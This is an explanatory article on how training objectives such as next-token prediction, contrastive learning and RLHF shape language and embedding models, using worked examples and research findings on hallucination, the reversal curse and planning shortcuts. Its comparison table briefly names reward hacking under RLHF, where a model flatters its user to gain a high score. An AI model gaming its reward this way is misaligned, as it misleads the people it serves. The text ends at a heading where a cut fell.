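# How training objectives shape what AI models do

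## What a training objective is

A training objective is the number that training a machine-learning model is meant to raise or lower. Usually lower is better, and the number is then called the loss. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. Engineers don't set these by hand. Training starts from random values and changes them in small steps, each meant to improve the objective slightly. It reinforces behaviour that improves the objective and puts no direct pressure on behaviour that leaves it unchanged.

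Four training objectives are common for language models, which read and write text, and embedding models, which turn texts or images into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Next-token prediction trains a model to continue text. Contrastive training makes a model score matching pairs, such as a question and its answer, higher than mismatched ones. Multi-task training combines several losses in one model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer.

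### How a loss acts on a model

Training is a loop in which the model produces an output and the loss turns that output into a single number. Backpropagation then calculates how the number would change if each parameter moved slightly. Each parameter moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loop repeats with new data. For a language model, the data is a body of text (a corpus), the output is a prediction of the next word, and the correct answer is the word that appears next in the text (Vassar College teaching slides, 2025). Nobody has to label the data, so any text can provide training examples.

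The gradient determines the direction of each step. For a single parameter, the gradient is the slope of the loss, which measures how fast the loss rises as the parameter increases. Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 5 the loss is 4 and the slope is also 4, so increasing *w* would raise the loss, and training decreases it. With a step size of 0.1 times the slope, *w* moves to 4.6 and the loss falls to 2.56. The next step takes *w* to 4.28 and the loss to about 1.64. A real model has a slope for each of its billions of parameters, and the gradient is the list of all of them. It points in the direction of steepest increase in the loss, so training moves the parameters the opposite way.

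The multiplier of 0.1 is the learning rate, which engineers have to tune. Training averages the gradient over a small random batch of examples, which is less erratic than using one example and faster than going through the whole dataset before every step (Charles University slides, 2025).

### Tokens, probabilities and cross-entropy

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The list of numbers that an embedding model produces for a whole document or image is also called an embedding. In both cases, similar items tend to have embeddings that are close together.

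A language model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) gives an example with a 32,000-token vocabulary. The model reads "The quick brown fox" and returns 32,000 probabilities that add up to 1. The next token in the training text is "jumps", so the loss depends on the probability the model assigned to that token.

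The score for that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. A model that treats all 32,000 tokens as equally likely has a loss of 10.37. The average of these scores over all positions is the cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The logarithm is used partly because sums of logarithms are much easier to handle than products of very small probabilities. For example, a model that treats all tokens as equally likely gives the nine-word sentence about the fox and the lazy dog a probability of about 2.84 × 10⁻⁴¹.

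The objective scores only the probability the model gave to the token that actually occurred, so "leaps" gets no more credit at this position than "refrigerator", even though "leaps" would make a good sentence. Any evidence that "leaps" deserves some probability after "The quick brown fox" has to come from other texts in the corpus.

Even a perfect predictor cannot bring the loss down to zero, because text is not fully predictable. The unavoidable part is the entropy of the data, a measure of its randomness. The avoidable part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones:

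$$\text{cross-entropy}(p, q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)$$

where $p$ is the true distribution, $q$ is the model's and $H(p)$ is the entropy. Take a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 90%. The entropy of the coin is 0.69 and the model's cross-entropy is 1.20, so the KL divergence is 0.51. A model that says 50% would have a divergence of zero and a loss of 0.69, and no model can do better.

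KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the form above, it grows very large when the model gives almost no probability to something that happens often. RLHF uses the reverse order for a different purpose, to penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that, under this identity, lowering a language model's next-token loss is the same as lowering the KL divergence, because the entropy of the data does not depend on the model's parameters. Training therefore moves the model's distribution towards that of the data, as far as the model's capacity allows. They also show that this alone does not link the model's growing certainty to correct answers. The loss compares the model with the training text, which may or may not be right.

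### Several objectives in sequence

A base model is a language model that has had only this training, on a large corpus. Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF that the corpus often contains 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. A base model completes text. In Lambert's example, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The continuation is reasonable as text but odd as an answer. Patel lists other behaviors of base models, such as responding to a question with more questions, because the training data includes lists of questions.

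Post-training covers all the training after pretraining. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which keeps the next-token loss but uses a much smaller dataset of questions with good answers. The post-trained model Tülu 3 405B completes the same opening with George W. Bush, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. RLHF then uses a different objective, a score learned from human comparisons of answers. Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. A Stanford University textbook similarly divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference alignment and reinforcement learning for reasoning. A current chat model is therefore trained on several objectives in sequence, and no single one accounts for what it does.

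Embedding models are trained differently, usually ending with a contrastive stage. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of similar texts together and pushes the others apart (*Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy*, 2025). A matching pair can be a webpage's title and its body, or a forum question and its answer. *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) describes the mainstream recipe as contrastive pretraining on unlabelled or loosely matched text, followed by contrastive training on carefully labelled examples. Models from the summer of 2026 still follow this recipe. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) has two contrastive stages, and *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) has three, the last of which mixes search with classification, clustering and judgements of similarity.

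Some models go beyond the standard recipe. One of the models in *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) finishes its training by learning to imitate the similarity scores of a second, "teacher" model. The final stage in *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025), called contrastive distillation, also uses a teacher. *Douyin Multimodal Embedding Model Technical Report* (2026) argues for going further because a loss on pairs optimises whether two items should be close without modelling which evidence makes them match. The second stage of that model's training adds a reconstruction task.

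### The four objectives compared

| Objective | What goes in | What the loss or reward scores | Best possible solution | What the model can then do | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Text from a corpus | The probability of the token that came next | The same probabilities as in the corpus, for every context | Continue text of almost any kind | Fluent falsehoods |
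| Contrastive training | Matching pairs and mismatched items | How far each match scores above the mismatches | Similarity that rises with how much likelier two items are to occur as a pair than by chance | Search, group and compare items | Blindness to details that the mismatches never tested |
| Multi-task training | Examples from several tasks | A weighted sum of the tasks' losses | The lowest weighted sum, which is a compromise where tasks conflict | Perform several tasks with shared parameters | Negative transfer: one task makes another worse |
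| RLHF | Prompts and the model's own answers | A learned estimate of human preference, minus a penalty for drift | The starting model's answers, reweighted towards those with a high reward | Answer requests in a way that people like | Reward hacking: a high score without the intended quality, as when a model flatters its user |

Multi-task training combines losses, so it overlaps with the other rows. For example, *Giga-Embeddings* uses a contrastive loss in its multi-task stage. The column for the best possible solution describes an ideal that no real model reaches, and much of what people observe in trained models depends on how far they are from that ideal.

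### The best solution and the trained model

A loss determines what the ideal solution outputs on the training data, but not how a finite model arrives at that output or what the model does with inputs unlike any it trained on.

The first gap appears even in arithmetic. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines small neural networks trained on addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some networks represent each number as an angle and add the angles, while others use a different method called the "Pizza" algorithm. The task is the same, but which method a network learns depends on design choices such as its width. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized large language models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by rotating it. The next-token loss doesn't specify a helix,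 which happened to be a way of getting the right token.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how a model handles unfamiliar inputs. They trained a small language model on strings with some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, such as *aaabbb*. Two rules define these strings: the counts match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. The researchers then gave the model openings that break the second rule, such as *abaa*, and checked whether its completion still obeyed the first by evening out the counts. Such openings never occur in the training data, so the model's completions of them don't affect the KL divergence.

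The model evened out the counts in 43.7% of cases on average. Reizinger and colleagues trained two further versions with an extra loss on rule-breaking openings. The version trained on completions that kept the counts equal reached 83%, while the one trained on completions that did not reached 0%. All three had nearly the same loss on ordinary strings, about 0.02, so models with similar test losses on familiar text can follow the rule at very different rates on rule-breaking openings. Because the two further versions needed an extra loss, the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce such a wide range. But the plain version alone ranged from 34% to 63% over 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. Its average is also far above the zero of an untrained network, so something other than the loss favours the rule.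 Researchers call this inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others.

The problem is generally called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes it as many models doing equally well on the training distribution but behaving differently elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) says this is true by definition, since the objective measures error only on data like the training data.

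Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a more realistic case in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and looked for the formula that best described its answers. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three did not involve distance. A comparison model given the true masses, velocities and positions recovered the correct law every time.

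This result is less damning than it may sound, because the model didn't need Newton's law to achieve a low loss. The simulation left out the pull of planets on each other, so each orbit is a simple ellipse that a good geometric rule like Kepler's can predict. Vafa and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on transcripts of Othello games. When they trained these models further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The models had kept the information needed to predict the next move but were less accurate about the rest of the board.

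Chance also plays a part in less artificial settings. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, differ greatly in benchmark accuracy from one random seed to another, even with the data in the same order. Their perplexity, which is cross-entropy on another scale, stays relatively stable. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between models that differ only in seed. This divergence would be zero on the training distribution if the models had all reached the ideal solution. They found that the models first grow more alike, then move apart, and only the larger ones become more alike again later in training. The models agree more on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on the rarer words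 that carry most of the content.

A model can give a bad answer for two reasons. The ideal solution to the training objective might give the same answer, in which case more training on that objective will not help. Or the ideal solution would give a better answer and the model falls short of it, in which case more data or a larger model might help.

Suppose a corpus contains ten texts that answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Six give the answer as Canberra, which is correct, and four give it as Sydney. Training uses only these texts and whatever the objective scores, with no separate access to the facts about Australia. Ideally, a base model would give Canberra a probability of 60% and Sydney 40%. RLHF also uses the preferences of people who compare the answers.

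## Next-token prediction: matching the distribution of text

The 60–40 split between Canberra and Sydney follows from the way the next-token loss scores a text. The chain rule of probability multiplies a model's next-token probabilities into a probability for the whole text:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose the software splits "Canberra" into the tokens "Can" and "berra". If a model gives "Can" a probability of 0.6 and then "berra" a probability of 1, it gives the whole word a probability of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

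The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the whole text's probability, divided by the number of tokens. A low loss therefore means the model gives a high probability to the texts people wrote.

### Solving the Australia example

Six of the ten texts in the example answer "Canberra" and four answer "Sydney". Let *q* be the probability the model gives to Canberra, with the rest going to Sydney. Its average loss on the answer is

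$$L(q)=-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this function is −0.6/*q* + 0.4/(1 − *q*), which is zero at *q* = 0.6. The loss is lowest there, at about 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Probability given to Canberra | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.98 |
| 99% | 1.85 |

The model that gives Canberra a probability of 99% is closest to the truth but has the worst score in the table. Almost all of its loss comes from the four texts that answer "Sydney", each with a loss of 4.61 nats. The slope of the loss at that point is steep and positive, so the next training step lowers the probability of the right answer. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models learn to predict what people would write, which can differ from what is true.

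The answer a user sees also depends on how the software picks a token from the probabilities. If it samples according to those probabilities, the ideal model answers "Sydney" four times in ten. If it always picks the most likely token, the model answers "Canberra" every time, but only because most of the texts were right, and it would always answer "Sydney" if most of them had said that instead.

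### Fluency, calibration and clues about the writer

Every token has equal weight in the average loss. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only the last word is wrong, and the model learns as much about English from the sentence as it would from a true one. Grammar, spelling and stock phrases recur in nearly every text, so learning them lowers the loss at many positions, while learning any one fact lowers it at only a few. A model can therefore write fluently about subjects on which it has learned few facts, which is one source of hallucination (plausible false statements that a model presents as fact).

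The ideal solution is also well calibrated, meaning that when it gives tokens a probability of 70%, those tokens come next 70% of the time. Otherwise, the model could lower its loss by adjusting the probability. But this calibration is to the frequencies of text. The 60% for Canberra is the share of writers who put Canberra, and it would be a poor estimate of the chance that Canberra is the capital. Later training can weaken this calibration, and RLHF often does.

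A model can also lower its loss by working out who is writing. Suppose five of the ten texts are encyclopedia pages that all say Canberra, and the other five are travel forum posts, one saying Canberra and four saying Sydney. The totals are still six and four. A model that can tell the two sources apart should give Canberra 100% on an encyclopedia page and 20% on the forum. Its loss is then 0 on the encyclopedia pages and 0.50 on the forum posts. Learning which writers get the capital wrong has lowered its average loss from 0.67 to 0.25, even though it has learned nothing new about Australia.

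Any feature of the context that helps separate the groups, such as spelling, vocabulary, dates or signs of expertise, is useful in the same way. After a prompt in the style of the forum, "Sydney" is the better prediction, so a base model can give the right answer after one prompt and the wrong one after another without any change in its parameters.

### Common strings and rare ones

Some tasks have one correct answer, regardless of what people usually write. A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet, and decoding it is mechanical. A perfect decoder would do equally well on a sensible sentence and on a meaningless string of words.

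A model that decodes imperfectly can lower its loss by also favouring plausible outputs. Suppose its partial decoding fits the correct string ten times better than a rival string, but the rival is a hundred times more common in English. The combined odds then favour the wrong string by ten to one. Training on text teaches the model which strings are common, which helps on most text but hurts when the right answer is unusual. Rare tasks are also at a disadvantage because they occupy few positions in the corpus and so contribute little to the average loss.

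*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested predictions of this kind on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. (Autoregression is the generation of text one token at a time, each based on the ones before.) GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the answer was a likely sequence of words and in 13% when it was an unlikely one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 had to put sentences into a cipher, it was correct for 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones.

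GPT-4 also did better when the task itself was common. Shifting letters by 13 places is a popular way to hide text online, over a hundred times more common than shifting them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher. When given the same sentence in the 12-place cipher, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is good English but unrelated to the input. In arithmetic, it correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

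These results fit the account based on the training objective, but they don't isolate the objective's effect. GPT-4 had also been through post-training, which McCoy and colleagues deliberately left out of their analysis. The effects also depend on the corpus, since the same loss would presumably favour 12-place ciphers if the corpus were full of them.

The follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, forming acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

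McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder because high scores can hide differences in difficulty. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1-preview sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, and far more on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common versions, even though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. Training for reasoning therefore reduced the effect in this model without removing it. The measurements date from September 2024 and are weak evidence of how large the gaps are in today's much stronger reasoning models.

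### Facts learned in one direction

The loss also explains a well-known failure of models from 2023, which often failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son even when they could name Tom Cruise's mother. In the training sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the loss scores the probability of the mother's name given her son's, but not the reverse, because his name comes first. Unless other texts state the fact in the opposite order, a model can predict the training text perfectly without being able to name her son.

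Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training text gave the description before the name, the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the training text gave the name first, its accuracy on such questions was close to zero, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Using more data, training larger models and adding other facts stated in both orders did not help.

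GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity when given the parent in only 33%. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which orders these facts appeared in the training data. The failure was limited to facts stored in the model's parameters, and GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt.

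Later work largely supports the explanation that a model learns what the loss makes it predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, a next-token model, with GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. GLM reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) kept the next-token loss but trained on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

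*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined objectives that hide words and train the model to restore them. It found that reversal works only if training explicitly makes the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Even then, the model seems to store the two directions separately, not as one fact that it can read either way. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to overcome the problem in ordinary left-to-right models by adding a form of regularisation to the training data. If so, left-to-right prediction does not make the curse inevitable, and much depends on which predictions the training data require.

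Some reversals are invalid. For example, "A dog is an animal" does not imply that an animal is a dog. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reversed question as a fair test only if the original fact supports the answer.

### Training on correct prefixes

During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even if its own predictions for those tokens were wrong. This method, called teacher forcing, lets the computer process all positions of a text at once, because no position depends on the model's output at an earlier one. When the model generates text after training, there is no correct text to supply, so it continues from its own output.

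This difference is the basis of a common criticism. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at every token. Its chance of getting 200 tokens right in a row is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely throughout and that only one sequence is acceptable, but in ordinary prose many continuations are acceptable.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept that errors can compound but consider this a problem of generation. If the model has learned an accurate predictor, software that checks its output and backtracks after a mistake could still recover the right answer. They also reject the claim that a next-token model can't plan in principle, because the chain rule can express any distribution over texts, including the texts of an excellent planner. They argue instead that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning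 an accurate predictor at all, in which case checking its output wouldn't recover a plan, because the model hasn't learned one.

### Finding a path on a star-shaped graph

Their test is a puzzle that is easy to solve backwards. Several paths lead out from a central node, and the model has to give the one that ends at a stated goal. For example, suppose the centre is 7, the goal is 4, and the model reads these connections in shuffled order: 1→4, 7→3, 5→1, 12→9, 7→5, 3→12. The answer is 7, 5, 1, 4. You can find it by working back from the goal, since only 1 leads to 4, only 5 leads to 1, and only 7 leads to 5.

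Under teacher forcing, the model also reads the correct answer so far, which makes most of the remaining steps trivial:

| Correct answer so far | Next node | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Choose between 3 and 5 by finding out which path reaches the goal |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Find the connection that starts at 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 4 | Find the connection that starts at 1 |

A model can predict every step but the first by looking up the next connection, which requires no planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. A model learns the shortcut quickly, and after that the later nodes add almost nothing to the loss, so the model learns almost nothing more from them.

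That leaves the first step, which requires a chain of backward lookups. If one lookup is wrong, the chain ends at an arbitrary node and the prediction is no better than a guess, so getting most of the chain right doesn't improve the loss. With 10 candidate operations for each of five lookups, only one of the 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations lowers the loss. Under certain assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

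Several models, including GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture, fitted 200,000 training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles of exactly the same shape, they were about as accurate as choosing a path at random, which is 20% with five paths.

Three further experiments support the explanation:

- When the researchers started a model on a randomly chosen path, it followed that path to the end in almost every case, whether or not it led to the goal. It had learned the shortcut.
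- When they trained models to write the answer backwards, from the goal to the centre, even models trained from scratch solved the puzzle. The task was well within the models' capacity.
- When they replaced the correct answer so far with meaningless placeholder tokens, the model had to predict the whole path from the puzzle alone. Most graphs then became too hard to fit even in training, but on some of the easier ones the models learned to solve new puzzles.

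The last method, teacherless training, suggests why predicting several tokens ahead can help. The model can't use the shortcut because it doesn't see the earlier nodes. The easiest node to work out is now the one just before the goal, and once the model can find that node, it can find the one before it. In the successful runs, accuracy did rise first for the later nodes and then for the earlier ones.

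This error differs from answering "Sydney". The puzzle determines the correct first node, so a model that fully minimized the next-token loss would always predict it. Training does not produce such a model, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it would favor the shortcut just as much with unlimited examples. They suspect that something similar happens with fiction, where an author may plan a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve. They did not test this, and writing a novel is very different from solving a puzzle on a star-shaped graph.

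Changing the data can also solve the puzzle. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) inserted a later piece of the path before the first step in some training examples and kept essentially the same loss. On short paths, accuracy rose to 100%, from 50% in puzzles with two paths, 20% in those with five and 5% in those with twenty. The improvement held even when the model generated its answer in the ordinary way, without first writing out a later piece. On paths twice as long, accuracy with ordinary generation remained near 50%, while the best version reached 91% by having the model generate an intermediate goal before starting. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to look ahead if the text puts the plan before the steps that depend on it.

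### Several tokens at a time

The path puzzle has one correct answer. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) study tasks that have many correct answers, where the aim is to produce new ones. They have in mind riddles such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question, because "sneakers" connects "shoes" and "spies".

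One of their tasks is a minimal version of this problem. Each "parent" in a network has several "children", and the model must generate two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. With teacher forcing, the parent is easy to predict because the model has already read both children. Training therefore does little to teach the model to choose a parent first, and the model has to learn which children go together. For 100 parents with 10 children each, it must learn on the order of 10,000 pairs of children instead of 1,000 links between parent and child. Next-token training can succeed on this task, but it needs much more data.

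The researchers measured the share of outputs that were valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. They fine-tuned a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on a mixture of the next-token and teacherless objectives. On this task and another involving triangles of connected nodes, it scored nearly five times as high as with next-token training alone, mostly because the next-token models often repeated their training examples.

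The benefits were less consistent elsewhere. In a model with 86 million parameters, teacherless training gave small gains or none. But a diffusion model of similar size, which fills in all the tokens over several rounds, did up to five times better than next-token training. Larger models trained to predict several tokens at once wrote only slightly more varied summaries of news articles, and on one of the two datasets the difference was not always noticeable. Nagarajan and colleagues, who ran these experiments, expect the gap on their artificial tasks to shrink as the training set grows.

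A more common form of multi-token prediction still gives the model the correct text up to the current position, but adds several outputs, one for each of the next few tokens. The output for the third token ahead cannot use the first two, so simple lookups from the preceding token no longer suffice. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) lists the large language model DeepSeek-V3 among the systems that use multi-token prediction, so the method is used well beyond toy problems. However, Nagarajan and colleagues cite evidence that it can make small models, of around 300 million parameters, worse.

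### Predicting concepts

Other researchers want models to predict units of meaning. The next-token loss treats "mom" as an error wherever the writer put "mother", as it did "leaps" in place of "jumps". Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, trained Llama-3-8B to accept any of a set of related nouns at a given position. They report better results than with token-level training on seven classification benchmarks, although a token-level baseline has the highest score on one of them, SNLI. The study is small, with about 8,000 training sentences in each version. The nouns can also be only loosely related. Those for "cake" include "pie" and "cookie", and a model that treats these as interchangeable departs from what the writer said.

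In the largest test so far, *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) trained a model with 8.9 billion parameters on 5.73 trillion tokens to predict both the next token and the next "concept". Each concept is the average of the model's internal representations of four tokens, so its definition doesn't rely on human categories. The predicted concept then helps the model choose the tokens.

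It reached the same next-token loss as OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data, after 51.3% of the tokens. After the first stage of training, it scored 2.45 points higher than OLMo-3-7B on average across a range of benchmarks. After a second stage on a different mixture of data, its lead fell to 0.59 points, and it was slightly worse at writing code.

Some of that advantage comes from size, since the new model has almost 2 billion more parameters than OLMo-3-7B. In shorter runs of 200 billion tokens, the Intern-NCP Team compared it with an ordinary model of equal size. The concept model nearly matched the ordinary model's loss with only 85% of the computation, and it clearly beat an ordinary model that used the same computation. Adding the concept-processing layers lowered the loss even without the concept objective, and the objective then lowered it further. The evidence so far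 therefore supports a gain in efficiency, only part of which comes from the new objective.

The same report gives a reason not to judge such objectives by loss alone. Across three successive versions of the second training stage, the final training loss fell while the benchmark results got worse. The Intern-NCP Team suspect the training data did not match the benchmarks well.

Matching the training data more closely also doesn't correct errors in it. A model that learns to predict concepts from the same ten texts still gets its best score by giving Sydney a probability of 40%, because Canberra and Sydney are different concepts as well as different words.

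## Why next-token prediction yields fluent falsehoods

Some of a language model's falsehoods, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, repeat people's errors in the training corpus. Others can arise even if the corpus contains no errors, as when a model invents a birthday for someone whose birthday it has never read. An ideal model would give every wrong date a probability of zero, but a real model, which learns from a finite amount of text, does not.

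### Falsehoods that people believe

Lin, Hilton and Evans published *TruthfulQA* in 2021 to measure the first kind. The benchmark has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and many people would wrongly say arthritis. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model could pass by declining to comment.

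The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. Larger models did better, as they usually do, on control questions, which changed a few words so that the misconception no longer applied. This fits the explanation that larger models had learned popular errors along with everything else. Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, which lowered GPT-3's score, but they did not use the GPT-Neo/J models to select questions.

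The trend did not last. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind compared two base models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 29.5%. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters but over four times as much training text, scored 43.6%. Chinchilla is also better at predicting text, so a model can improve at prediction without repeating more misconceptions. Its score rose to 66.7% when the prompt included ten example questions with answers. The examples may have helped by marking the text as the work of a careful writer, although they also show the model the format.

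*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that post-training with RLHF and related methods further reduces how often models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest, partly because its questions have been public for five years and recent models may have trained on them.

### Errors from error-free text

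Most of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concerns the second kind of falsehood. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a model generates fluent falsehoods, even if every training text is true. Their proof relates generating text to the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

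Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, sampled as often as they occur in the training distribution. The other half are errors, picked at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test without extra training, because it already gives every text a probability. If there are |E| plausible errors, the rule is to label a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is then

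$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test items it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real text they make up.

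The factor of two comes from the two ways of labelling an item wrongly:

- **An error labelled valid.** The model generates this error with a probability above 1/|E|. But the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because errors fill half of it. The model therefore generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.
- **A valid text labelled an error.** This happens when the model gives a valid text too little probability. If such texts make up a large share of real text, a calibrated model must put a similar share of its probability on texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each has at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

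Suppose a model was never trained on a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. The only date it mislabels is the true one, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

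### Why cross-entropy keeps the calibration term small

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and the cross-entropy loss tends to make it small. Let *T* be the set of texts above the threshold, $p$ the distribution of the training data and $\hat p$ the model's distribution. Now multiply the model's probabilities for all texts in *T* by a factor *s*, and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. The loss becomes

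$$L(s) = \text{constant} - p(T)\ln s + \ln\big(s\,\hat p(T) + 1 - \hat p(T)\big)$$

At *s* = 1, the slope of this function is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, changing *s* can lower the loss. For example, suppose the model gives these texts a total probability of 70%, but they make up only 60% of real text. The slope is then 0.1, and reducing *s* to about 0.64 brings the total down to 60%, where the loss is lowest.

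A large network can approximate such a simple adjustment, so training should remove most of δ. A small δ is a weak form of calibration because δ compares only two totals, and even a model that treats all texts as equally likely satisfies it.

The argument applies to any model that learns to match a distribution of text, whether or not it predicts tokens from left to right. Predicting several tokens or whole concepts at a time would therefore not avoid the problem.

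### Birthdays that appear once

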